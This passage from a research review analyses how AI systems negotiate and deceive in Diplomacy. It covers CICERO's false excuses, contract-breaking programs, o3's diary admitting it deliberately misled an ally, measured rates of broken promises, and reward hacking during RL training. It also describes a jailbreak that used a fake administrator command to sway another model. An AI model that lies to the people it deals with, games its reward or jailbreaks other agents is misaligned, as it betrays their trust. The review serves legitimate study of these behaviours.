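These examples show that Meta's description of CICERO needed qualifying, but they don't show how often CICERO misled people. Park and colleagues report finding many cases but give no rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments about moves and found that CICERO had fewer per message than people did. That count doesn't cover invented excuses or false friendship, but it makes "expert liar" hard to justify as a general description.

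### Silence and a convenient excuse

Markus Zijlstra, a member of the CICERO project who knew how it chose its messages, writes in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that CICERO generally would not lie about what it was doing. This supports Meta's central claim. He also remembers CICERO going silent before its attacks, which fits the claim because it sent nothing when its filters rejected every honest draft. His account provides inside knowledge that the logs lack, but it is not independent evidence and includes no counts.

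*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes deception as neither a design goal nor an anticipated outcome. That may be right about false statements, but the designers clearly expected CICERO to withhold information, since they built one of the filters to do so. Few Diplomacy players would call it dishonest to keep an attack secret from its target, but silence is more misleading when the target is relying on a promise that CICERO has already abandoned.

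CICERO often said on the next turn that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time, and this excuse is harder to defend. It was false unless the message had arrived at the very last moment, because CICERO updated its plans whenever it received one. Zijlstra recalls that CICERO would also claim it would have changed its orders if it had seen the message. That was probably false too, since it had taken the message into account and still chosen those orders.

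Saving an alliance with this excuse could be very valuable. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends. After two seasons of conflict, the chance of reconciliation was only 7%.

Zijlstra's account of these apologies may be better evidence for Park and colleagues than the North Sea exchange. The excuse was a claim about the past, so a later change of plan cannot explain it. CICERO also used it repeatedly, and it helped CICERO keep allies, which fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception. Zijlstra, who had worked on the project and was defending CICERO's general honesty, had little reason to make this up. Researchers could search the logs to find out how common the excuse was, since its wording is fairly predictable and it follows a turn on which CICERO had stopped replying.

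CICERO could have learned the excuse without anyone at Meta wanting it to deceive people. *AI Deception* cites CICERO's training on a "truthful" subset of games as an effort to make it honest, but the dialogue model learned from the full collection of games, which presumably included many false excuses.

CICERO's silence before an attack also differs from the behavior of the betrayers in the 2015 study, who kept writing and sounded unusually positive. Players told Peskov and colleagues that signs of lying include evasiveness and shorter messages, so silence might alert an experienced opponent in a slow game. In a five-minute blitz turn, people often have no time to answer everyone, which makes the silence less suspicious and the apology easier to believe. CICERO's approach to betrayal may have worked partly because the league was so fast.

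### Intention and long-term trust

Messages and orders can show that a player broke a promise, but Peskov and colleagues had to ask the players what they intended. The players might have mislabeled some messages or not yet decided what to do. CICERO's intents are better evidence in one respect, because they are the plans it used to write its messages rather than a later description of them. But they cover only moves, and much of the dispute is about friendliness, silence and excuses.

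It is even harder to tell from a record whether allies had come to trust each other. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, friendships that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for those that had lasted ten or more. Perhaps players learned to trust allies who kept helping them. But some pairs may have been more likely to reach ten seasons because they had little to gain from attacking each other, and their support orders could look the same as those of allies who trusted each other.

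A neighbor who cooperated with CICERO until 1908 might have trusted it, or might have had easier targets elsewhere. These explanations are hard to tell apart in CICERO's league games, which were short and anonymous. Asking players during the game whom they trusted, and why, would help.

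## Changed rules that isolate cooperation and negotiation

In standard Diplomacy, a player can gain a supply center by persuading a neighbor to help or by outmaneuvering them, and the score is the same either way. Some researchers have therefore changed the rules so that one skill matters more. No-press games remove conversation, and the two-player version removes alliances. Other variants keep agreements between players and are designed to measure them.

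### Contracts instead of conversation

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) replaced conversation with formal contracts. They started with a no-press program that had learned from human games and then improved by playing itself. Some copies could make deals and others could not, but all used the same neural networks to choose and judge moves, so any difference in their results came from the deals.

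A contract restricts what two players may order on the next turn. For example, Red might agree to move from Piedmont to Marseilles and to stay out of Burgundy, while Green agrees to move from Brest to Gascony. The researchers tested two ways of reaching a contract:

- **Mutual Proposal** allows only a peace contract. Each player tells each of the others whether it wants peace, and the contract takes effect if both sides do. Neither may then attack the other's units or supply centers, or help anyone else to.
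- **Propose-Choose** covers every order that both players will give. Each player offers one contract to each of the others, then picks one from all those it has made or received. A deal needs both sides to pick each other, so a greedy offer will probably lose to somebody else's fairer one.

The programs judged a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. In Propose-Choose, they looked for the contract with the highest product of the two sides' gains, a rule that game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution:

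(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances of winning with the deal, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. Suppose both have a 10% chance without a deal. A contract that raises both to 14% scores 4 × 4 = 16, while one that raises them to 18% and 11% scores 8 × 1 = 8. The programs would choose the first, although the second adds more in total. They also took into account the deals each side could make with someone else, since a player with a good alternative needs a better offer.

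The negotiating programs won up to 56% more often than the silent ones with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with Propose-Choose. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, so the highest ratio presumably came from games with six negotiators and one silent program. If so, each negotiator won about 15.6% of the time, only slightly more than an equal share, and the silent program won about 6.3%. The deals mostly hurt the player left out. Diplodocus-High likewise did worse than average as the only silent player among programs that could talk.

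### What happened when programs could break their word

The first set of games made contracts binding, although Diplomacy's rules do not. Kramár and colleagues then added programs that could break them. A Simple Deviator signs a contract, then ignores it when choosing its orders. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, works out the best reply, and breaks the contract whenever that looks even slightly better. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

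The researchers tried two defenses. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with a player who has broken a contract with them. This reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still come out ahead when few players used it. Sanctioning Agents go further, and from then on choose the orders with the highest value of:

own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning

Suppose one set of orders gives the Sanctioning Agent a 15% chance of winning and the deviator 20%, while another gives them 13% and 12%. The agent picks the second, lowering its own chance by two points to lower the deviator's by eight. In DeepMind's summary of the research, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) call this "an opponent with a grudge". When most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won significantly more often than Conditional Deviators.

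Conditional Deviators break contracts even for tiny gains, so they provoke retaliation early. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents.

| Learned Deviator's results | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
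|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Wins in games where it broke a contract | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

An advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Luck could easily produce a difference that small, even over the roughly 40,000 games played with each setting. The researchers also reported the best of several settings, so the true advantage may be zero. The 53% win rate doesn't show that betrayal works well, because the program waited until it was in a strong position before betraying anyone.

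Counting broken promises can be a misleading way to measure honesty. The Learned Deviator kept more than 99% of its contracts but was still a bad ally near the end of a game. Kramár and colleagues point out that people sometimes play this way too. CICERO rarely broke its commitments, but the few it broke could also have been very damaging.

Punishment also hurts the punisher. The Sanctioning Agents kept punishing anyway because the researchers programmed them to, and a program that learned only from its own results might stop. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to stable, but not completely stable. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system of reputations, might keep players honest, but CICERO's anonymous league had neither.

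These experiments isolate the ability to find a deal both sides want and decide whether to keep it. They also make broken promises easy to count. A program's orders either satisfy a contract or don't, so there is no need for the error-prone parser that Wongkamjan and colleagues needed.

But the contracts leave out most of what people do when they negotiate. The programs cannot explain a plan, apologize, ask a question or make a vague promise. Each contract involves two players and lasts one turn, so a player cannot offer help now in return for a favor next year. All the reported games were between programs. A person could play by choosing contracts from a menu, but the programs might do badly, because nothing kept their later training close to human play. DORA had trouble with human partners for a similar reason.

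### Points for disarming

Contracts change how players cooperate, but they still compete for a fixed total. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the variant of that name, argues that the fixed total makes the standard game a poor test of cooperation. No deal can make all seven players better off, and skilled players put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining others.

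Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map, the orders and the private messages, but changes the scoring. Each winter, every player earns:

welfare points = supply centers − units

The game ends after a fixed number of years, and nobody wins by reaching 18 centers. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Players can disband units they would normally keep. Each unit they disband earns them a point a year but leaves their centers easier to take.

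Suppose France and Germany have four centers and four units each, with three winters left to score. Each must decide now, without knowing the other's choice, whether to disband all its units. Assume an armed power can capture all of a defenseless neighbor's centers within a year, but two armed powers cannot take any from each other. Everyone disbands in the last winter, when no attack can follow.

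| | Germany disarms | Germany stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| **France disarms** | France 12, Germany 12 | France 4, Germany 16 |
| **France stays armed** | France 16, Germany 4 | France 4, Germany 4 |

If both disarm, each earns four points in each of the three winters. If only France disarms, it earns four points in the first winter and nothing afterward. Germany earns nothing that first winter, but captures all of France's centers during the next year, disbands, and collects eight points in each of the last two winters. If both stay armed, they earn nothing until they disband at the end.

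Staying armed never leaves France worse off, and it leaves France four points better off if Germany disarms. The same is true for Germany, so both may stay armed and finish with four points each when they could have had twelve. They might do better by disarming partway. If two units each are enough for defense, each country can earn two points in each of the first two winters and four in the last, or eight in total.

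With more players, the others can punish an attacker. Mukobi and colleagues prove this for a simplified board on which each player has one unit and one home center, and captures one more center in the first year. If the game lasts T years and all players disband their units in year k, each earns 2T − k + 1 points. In a ten-year game, each player earns 20 points if they all disband in the first year and 11 if they wait until the last.

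With at least six players, disarming together is a Nash equilibrium in almost every case, because if one player attacks, the others can rebuild and take the attacker's centers. The proof fails if the players disarm two years before the final year, when an attacker may have time to profit and the others may not have time to respond. The equilibrium also relies on a threat the players might not want to carry out, since rebuilding units loses them points. Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents had the same problem.

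### Peaceful and easy to rob

Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models available in 2023. Each model played five games, controlling all seven powers in each. The games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages a turn. The main score was the geometric mean of the seven players' average points per year, so it was zero if any player had no points. Players who shared the centers as evenly as possible and disarmed after the first year would score about 4.8.

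GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a program that chose orders at random, but many models did not. Even the best models fell well short of perfect cooperation, partly because they left some supply centers unclaimed.

Models scored much lower in this game without messages, and their scores tended to rise with more rounds of messages, although they were about as good at giving valid orders either way. The scoring changed how GPT-4 behaved. In standard Diplomacy it captured other players' centers far more often than in this game, and regularly described its attacks as defensive. Playing Germany, it told France it would move into Brest, a French home center, as "a defensive move, not an offensive one".

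Mukobi and colleagues tested whether the peace would survive an attack by building an exploiter that imitated a peaceful player and then turned on the others. It used GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had ten units or fewer in total, then switched to a no-press program to attack. Once it had more than ten centers, or only two years remained, it went back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points.

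A single exploiter could profit from the attack. Adding a second reduced the gain for each, because they had to share the captured centers and the researchers hadn't designed them to work together. These measurements are rough, since the researchers played only one game for each choice of exploiting powers, and the reported score comes from the most successful choice.

The GPT-4 players' reasoning is clearer evidence of the problem. After Germany had captured an English home center and built three new units, France wrote that it was glad "our peaceful coexistence continues". Austria noted Germany's aggression but disbanded its only unit anyway. In another game, Russia took all of Turkey's centers, but Turkey still concluded that disbanding units had been a successful strategy.

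Welfare Diplomacy isolates the ability to reach an agreement that benefits everyone and to protect it from cheats. Tactics still matter, because players have to defend their centers and the exploiter's attacks came from a program trained for the standard game. The game also leaves out a common difficulty in real negotiation, working out what the other side wants, because everyone knows that the others want points.

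Mukobi and colleagues report no games with human players. They asked Diplomacy players for their opinions of the rules, but none of the respondents had played the variant. Most liked it, though some worried that a country could retreat behind an unbreakable defensive line and collect points for the rest of the game. Respondents thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree on peace early and keep to it, and expected betrayals near the end. GPT-4's peaceful games may therefore have been very different from games between people.

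### Newer models

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on six strategy games, including Welfare Diplomacy, with separate scores for planning, social reasoning and teamwork. Across the six games, it found that each model had different weaknesses and none was generally competent.

Results from much simpler games suggest that newer models would not all be as trusting as GPT-4 was. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, where each player gains by not cooperating. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varied widely across 25 models and 38 games, with GPT-5 Nano cooperating 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Neither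 result can predict how the same models would score in Welfare Diplomacy, where players negotiate over many turns and can punish an attacker.

But the differences between models show why having one model play every power is a lenient test. A trusting model looks very cooperative when all its neighbors are equally trusting. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), another set of simple games, scores were six points lower on average when different models played each other, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

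### Negotiating through a translator

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae used Welfare Diplomacy in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (June 2026) to study what happens when negotiators depend on machine translation. Copies of one language model, Gemma-4-31B, played all seven powers in four-year games. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Germany, France and Austria wrote in German, French or Arabic, depending on the game. One of five smaller models translated the messages between the two groups. They ran five games for each combination of language and translator, or 75 translated games in total.

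The researchers also ran games in a single language, games without messages, and games with random messages. Players did best when they could exchange meaningful messages, so the content of the messages mattered as well as the amount. The imitation agents in Meta's simulations seemed to respond only to the amount.

Translation had little effect on how many welfare points the players earned, but it had more effect on how well they coordinated. French and Arabic translation tended to cause more failed orders and more clashes between units than playing in a single language did. German translation had the opposite effect, possibly because it made the English messages more formal.

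A standard automatic score for translation quality predicted these results poorly. It heavily penalized translators that added phrases such as "here is the translation", though these made almost no difference to the games. It was much less sensitive to errors in the game's abbreviations, such as those for map regions, and missed cases where "disarmament" became "armament". Both kinds of error correlated with more failed orders, at 0.32 each.

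That correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in failed orders, and Mohammed and colleagues stress that it doesn't establish a cause. The translators confused armament with disarmament only 46 times, less than once a game. A translator that made this mistake probably made others. The same four countries also wrote in English in every translated game, so the results may partly depend on which countries those were.

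The study changes only the translation and keeps the players and rules the same, so it isolates how much negotiators need to understand each other's exact words. It leaves out differences in culture and negotiating style, because the same model produces every message in both languages. No people played, so the study cannot show whether people would catch a mistranslated promise to disarm before acting on it.

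## Tournaments played only by language models

Contracts and Welfare Diplomacy change the rules, but most tournaments since 2025 have kept the standard ones and put general-purpose language models in all seven seats. Researchers can repeat these games many times because they don't have to recruit players or wait for replies, and they can read the private notes each model wrote before it moved. Alex Duffy built one of these tournaments, AI Diplomacy, for the technology publication Every, which streamed the games live in June 2025. Duffy and colleagues then used the same kind of harness for larger experiments.

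### What a model reads and writes

The harness describes the board in text. For each region a player holds, it lists the neighboring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centers to capture, with a route to each. The model also receives recent orders and their results, its current goals, its private diary, and its own rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

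These descriptions may contain mistakes. Duffy and colleagues print an example for an Italian army in Venice that wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply center and sends the army to Vienna through Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna directly. The errors may have come from shortening the example for publication. If the models received text like this, it would have misled all of them.

Before each set of moves, the models negotiate in rounds. In each round, all seven write at the same time, to one player or to everybody, so none can reply to a message until the next round. Duffy and colleagues allowed three rounds in their main tests. Every's *AI Diplomacy* let each model send up to five messages in a negotiation phase.

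When negotiation ends, each model writes itself a summary, because it won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders. The instructions tell it to include the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them." The summary gives researchers a record of what the model planned before it moved, much like CICERO's intents. The instructions also remind the model every turn that it could break its agreements.

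The model then writes its orders with the help of a list of legal ones. The list includes orders to support the model's own units but leaves out orders to support other players' units, which the model is instructed to work out from the map. A model that has promised to support an ally therefore gets less help with that order than with its own attacks. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the harness repeats the request, and if that fails too, the unit holds.

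A game ends when a player wins or when it reaches a set final year, which was 1925 in the main tests. In some games, Every let play continue much longer. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* reports that one game lasted more than 40 game years and that the longest took 36 hours to play.

### The games Every streamed

Every entered 18 models, with seven playing in each game. They included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports that o3 won most of 15 games, that Gemini 2.5 Pro won one, and that R1 came close to winning more than once, though Every mentions "dozens of games". Fifteen games would be about six per model on average, which is enough to suggest that o3 was strong but not to rank the other 17.

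To identify lies, Every compared the models' messages with their diaries. In one game, o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that it was ready to "exploit German collapse". This is stronger evidence of a lie than anything in CICERO's published conversations, because o3 recorded its own deception. In another game, o3 persuaded Claude to leave an alliance with Gemini by raising the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. The moves alone can't show whether o3 had planned this from the start.

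Every also described o3 as keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns, and the Claude models as preferring peace even when it meant certain defeat. These impressions come from games Every picked as highlights, so they don't show how often either happened. Duffy and colleagues later found some support for the impression of Claude. Most models rated the other powers as more hostile as they gained supply centers, and Claude Opus 4 was the exception. But a model could rate a neighbor as friendly in its diary and still attack it.

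Language models have since competed against each other in other games of deception. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a hidden evil team must bluff to avoid execution.

### Twelve models play France

*Democratizing Diplomacy*, which the AAAI conference published in March 2026, gives the number of models it tested as both 16 and 13. Its lists name about two dozen, but its table of scores covers 12. Each of those 12 played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Testing one model cost between $15 and $250.

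The table shows each model's average Game Score, which mostly rewards survival and supply centers. The last column gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

| Model playing France | Game Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
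| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The test separates the top six models from the bottom five but gives little evidence about the order within either group. First and sixth place are 3.1 points apart, which is no more than o3's margin of error. Gemma's score of 29.4 is roughly what France would earn by surviving until 1925 with four or five centers.

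Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better. This is true as a broad trend, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outscored a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. They also report that Game Scores rise with Chatbot Arena ratings. The correlation is 0.65, so the ratings account for about 42% of the variation in scores across these twelve models. Llama 3.3 had the lowest Arena rating of the twelve but came sixth.

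Some of the differences between the models come from how reliably they write legal orders. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Most models made more errors as they gained units, but o3's errors barely increased. A model that can keep track of twelve units has a large advantage over one that can't, regardless of how well it negotiates.

Duffy and colleagues repeated the test of the two leading models, o3 and Kimi-K2, without messages to separate tactical skill from negotiation. o3 won by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) when the models could exchange messages. The other players rated o3 much more warmly than Kimi-K2, so the researchers suggest that friendships had held o3 back from taking its allies' territory.

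The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the first gap and 2.4 for the second. The gaps differ by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so messages may not have changed o3's lead at all.

### Changing the instructions

At first, the models often held their positions instead of moving. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and holding rarely wins. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, making them more aggressive each time. The final version included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and an instruction to list the centers the model would capture. Mistral-Small's hold rate fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%.

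Devstral-Small also won more games with the rewritten instructions. Playing France, it won three games out of ten with the original instructions and nine out of ten with the most aggressive ones. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The most aggressive version also contained more examples of support orders, so the improvement may have come partly from clearer explanations.

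Models differ in how much they gain from such coaching. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Duffy describes GPT-5 as a "patsy" that became a formidable player when given an aggressive prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model without an aggressive prompt. The accompanying chart covers 20 games in which the models played France against weaker opponents. Whether GPT-5 or Claude looks like the better Diplomacy player can therefore depend on the prompt.

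Duffy and colleagues ranked the twelve models using their simpler prompts, which they say keep instruction to a minimum to avoid biasing the models. But these prompts aren't neutral either, since the standard one tells each model to "Expand aggressively" and to avoid passive hold moves. The ranking might be quite different if the models were told to play safely and keep promises.

Comparing prompts over full games uses a lot of text, so the researchers also developed critical state analysis, in which they save a game at an important moment and replay that single phase between 30 and 120 times with one thing changed. This uses about one-eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would. With Devstral-Small playing all seven powers, three changes produced more successful orders: repeating the list of possible moves, explaining support with twelve examples, and leaving out the record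 of earlier orders. The explanation of support mostly improved ordinary moves, though, and did little for support orders.

Replaying one phase works well for this kind of question because an order succeeds or fails at once. It is less suited to studying alliances, where a player who does a favor may not benefit from it until years later in the game.

### Persuading six enemies

Duffy and colleagues used the same method to study persuasion. They set up a position in spring 1920 in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over in one phase of negotiation. Mistral-Small played the other six. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini took turns as Turkey. Each tried six persuasion methods 20 times, for 360 trials. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

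Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy hardly worked. Lies and sincere apologies did better, with lies succeeding 11% of the time. The most effective method was a jailbreak, a message written to override the recipient's instructions. Turkey pasted in a fake command from an administrator to obey and to answer "Yes, my liege." The jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time and shifted the ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

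The jailbreak result suggests that a model could win all-model tournaments by exploiting a weakness in how another model reads text, and its score would look the same as if it had negotiated well. The trials used only one recipient, a small model from 2025 with no instructions to resist, so the jailbreak may not work on stronger models.

The results for the ordinary methods are harder to interpret, because an attempt counted as a success if the recipient changed its label for another power. Mistral-Small could stop labeling Turkey an enemy and still attack it on the next move. A better measure would be whether the recipients' orders became less hostile, which would be easy to check using the saved positions.

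### Counting broken promises

To count betrayals, Duffy and colleagues examined 32 games, eight by each of four models, and followed only the player of France. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in that player's messages, and another judged whether the player's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The table breaks the figures down by type of promise.

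| Model | Non-aggression | Staying out of a conflict | Joint attack | Supporting a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or to support another unit. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understand strategic trade-offs, because they keep easy promises but break those that would limit their options.

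Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a non-aggression pact by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must write a correct order that the harness doesn't list for it. The judge's instructions counted failing to provide promised support as breaking a promise, so a model that tried to help but got the order wrong could be counted as betraying its ally.

The first two columns are better evidence of betrayal, since a model rarely invades a neighbor by mistake. The models also differ most in these columns. Kimi-K2 broke nearly half of its non-aggression promises and Gemini less than a fifth, while their figures for joint attacks are almost the same. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini, but this explains little of the gap between their overall rates of broken promises. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

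The judges are another source of doubt. The first judge's instructions treated phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as possible promises, so a suggestion that nobody accepted might count as one. In a check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges agreed 84% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement scored 0.5, where 1 is perfect. All three were the same model with different amounts of randomness, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. These rates are also shares of promises, so they cannot be compared with the 0.8% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for CICERO's messages to people, which is a share of all messages.

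Kimi-K2 behaved very differently in two games. In the first, it played France and threatened war unless Italy, played by Devstral-Small, withdrew two armies. Italy withdrew both, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. In the second, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave up Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, in return for a ceasefire. Russia kept attacking and took Turkey's last center in fall 1905. Kimi-K2 accepted defeat politely and passed on some intelligence about Italy.

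Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. It would have had to infer that strength from messages and moves, since the prompts they print identify players only by power. A simpler explanation is that Kimi-K2 responded to the positions on the board, where France was winning and Turkey was in trouble. Swapping the models while keeping the positions would help to show whether the opponent or the position mattered.

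### *DipLLM* against CICERO

*DipLLM* reports that a fine-tuned language model outperformed CICERO. The model played no-press games against copies of other programs, so the result applies only to choosing moves.

A language model that writes all its orders at once has too many combinations to consider. *DipLLM*'s program chooses orders one unit at a time, basing each on those it has already given. It learned from up to 500 games that DipNet, the 2019 imitation program, played against itself, with a human-regularized search estimating the value of the moves. Against six DipNets, it averaged 29.4% of the points. It averaged 9.9% without this training, and 0.8% when it was trained but wrote all its orders at once.

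In the main comparison, one program played against six copies of another, with both drawn from a pool of five.

| Program | Average score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| *DipLLM* | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| CICERO, moves only | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

To save time, every program in this comparison played its first choice of orders without search, so CICERO played without its planner as well as without its messages. In a second test, one *DipLLM* agent faced six copies of CICERO that did search, and it still won more than one game in seven. This result is more impressive because six copies of one program usually work well together against an outsider.

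The main text doesn't give the number of games, and the standard errors imply conflicting numbers. An error of 0.7 points on how often *DipLLM* survived implies about 5,000 games, while an error of 0.1 points on how often it was eliminated implies about 200,000. Even with 5,000 games each, a lead of 2.2 points is unlikely to be luck. But the lead depends on which agents are in the pool, as it did for DORA and SearchBot, and this pool included DipNet, whose games *DipLLM* had learned from.

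*DipLLM* also claims to have used only 1.5% of CICERO's training data, though the figure for CICERO is an estimate based on the computing power it used. The comparison somewhat favors *DipLLM*, because DipNet had already learned from human games before it produced data for the new program.

### What changes when a model trains on Diplomacy

The models in Duffy and colleagues' tests had no special training for the game. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B on full-press Diplomacy by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a reward more likely. They did two training runs, each of which produced 3,200 records of play. The model improved in only one of the runs.

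The reward was one point for each center gained, minus one for each lost, with a smaller bonus for holding more centers than at the start. The model also earned 0.02 points for every message it sent during a movement phase, whatever its content, so fifty messages were worth as much as capturing a center. Yan and colleagues report reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in a way its trainers didn't intend, and a bonus like this seems likely to encourage it. Games also lasted only ten phases, a few game years at most, so the model had little chance to learn the later consequences of betrayal.

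There were thousands of long game records, too many to read by hand, so the researchers searched for patterns automatically. They fed 900 records from the successful run into another language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match a recognizable idea. They looked for features that became more or less common during training and grouped similar ones. The patterns included correcting a mistake mid-thought, asking questions to gather information, dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", switching languages mid-conversation, and posing as Napoleon.

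In a test of these patterns, language-model judges read two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and chose which came first. Knowing about a pattern significantly improved their answers for 26 of the 29 groups, but for only 3 of 14 patterns that a language model had suggested after reading summaries of the games.

One of the 11 failed hypotheses was that the model proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. This failure does not show that training had no effect on deception, because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long (less than 200 words), usually too short to contain both a pact and the secret plan against it. A fair test would compare the model's private notes with its messages over a whole turn.

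Yan and colleagues also added what they had learned to the instructions of an untrained model, and its score rose by 14.2%. But in a user study, most of the patterns didn't help people tell early play from late, and some that had seemed helpful made them worse at it. Reading a few striking messages from a tournament may be a similarly poor way to learn how a model plays.

### Seven copies of Claude with memories

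Most of these tournaments start each game afresh, but *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) let the players remember earlier games. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a Diplomacy variant set in China's Warring States period, with 27 supply centers. A player won by holding 14 centers, or by holding the most after 20 rounds. After each game, every copy wrote down lessons for itself, and it received up to eight of these lessons before giving orders in later games.

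Chan ran 61 games under six conditions, which differed only in the instructions for Han, the smallest and weakest state. In the control games, Han received a general prompt to reflect. In three other conditions, it had to interpret a tarot reading, a reading from the I Ching (an ancient Chinese book of divination), or an I Ching reading with the English commentary scrambled. The table gives the results for these four conditions. In the other 20 games, Han used the I Ching only during play or only between games.

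| Han's instructions | Games | Most notable result |
|---|---|---|
| General reflection | 11 | Yan won 7 |
| I Ching | 10 | Qin won none |
| Tarot | 10 | Qin won 5 |
| Scrambled I Ching | 10 | Qi won 5 |

Han never won, but the winners differed between conditions by more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.001). The readings seem to have had little direct influence, since they made no significant difference to how often Han held its ground in 960 separate decisions without memories or other players. Chan concludes that small differences grew as the players built up memories and reacted to one another.

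That could be right, but the statistics treat the 41 games as independent, and they weren't. Each condition was a single series in which the players carried lessons from one game to the next. If Yan won early and everyone learned from it, its later wins were partly a result of the first. Ten such games are therefore closer to one observation than to ten. Running the control series several times would show whether Yan usually dominates without the I Ching or whether the dominant state changes from series to series.

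## What a win among language models says about play against people

In Duffy and colleagues' test, o3 had the highest average score of twelve language models, but it might not do best against people. The order might change with different opponents, and o3 might have scored well because its rivals agree to too much or because the harness happens to suit it. Researchers have tested some of these possibilities, mostly in games other than Diplomacy.

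### What the games establish

Games without human players can still support some conclusions. General-purpose models can play a full game of Diplomacy with mostly legal orders, and Duffy and colleagues report that even a 24-billion-parameter model can finish one for about $1. These games can also separate strong models from weak ones against a fixed set of opponents and show how much a model's results depend on its prompt.

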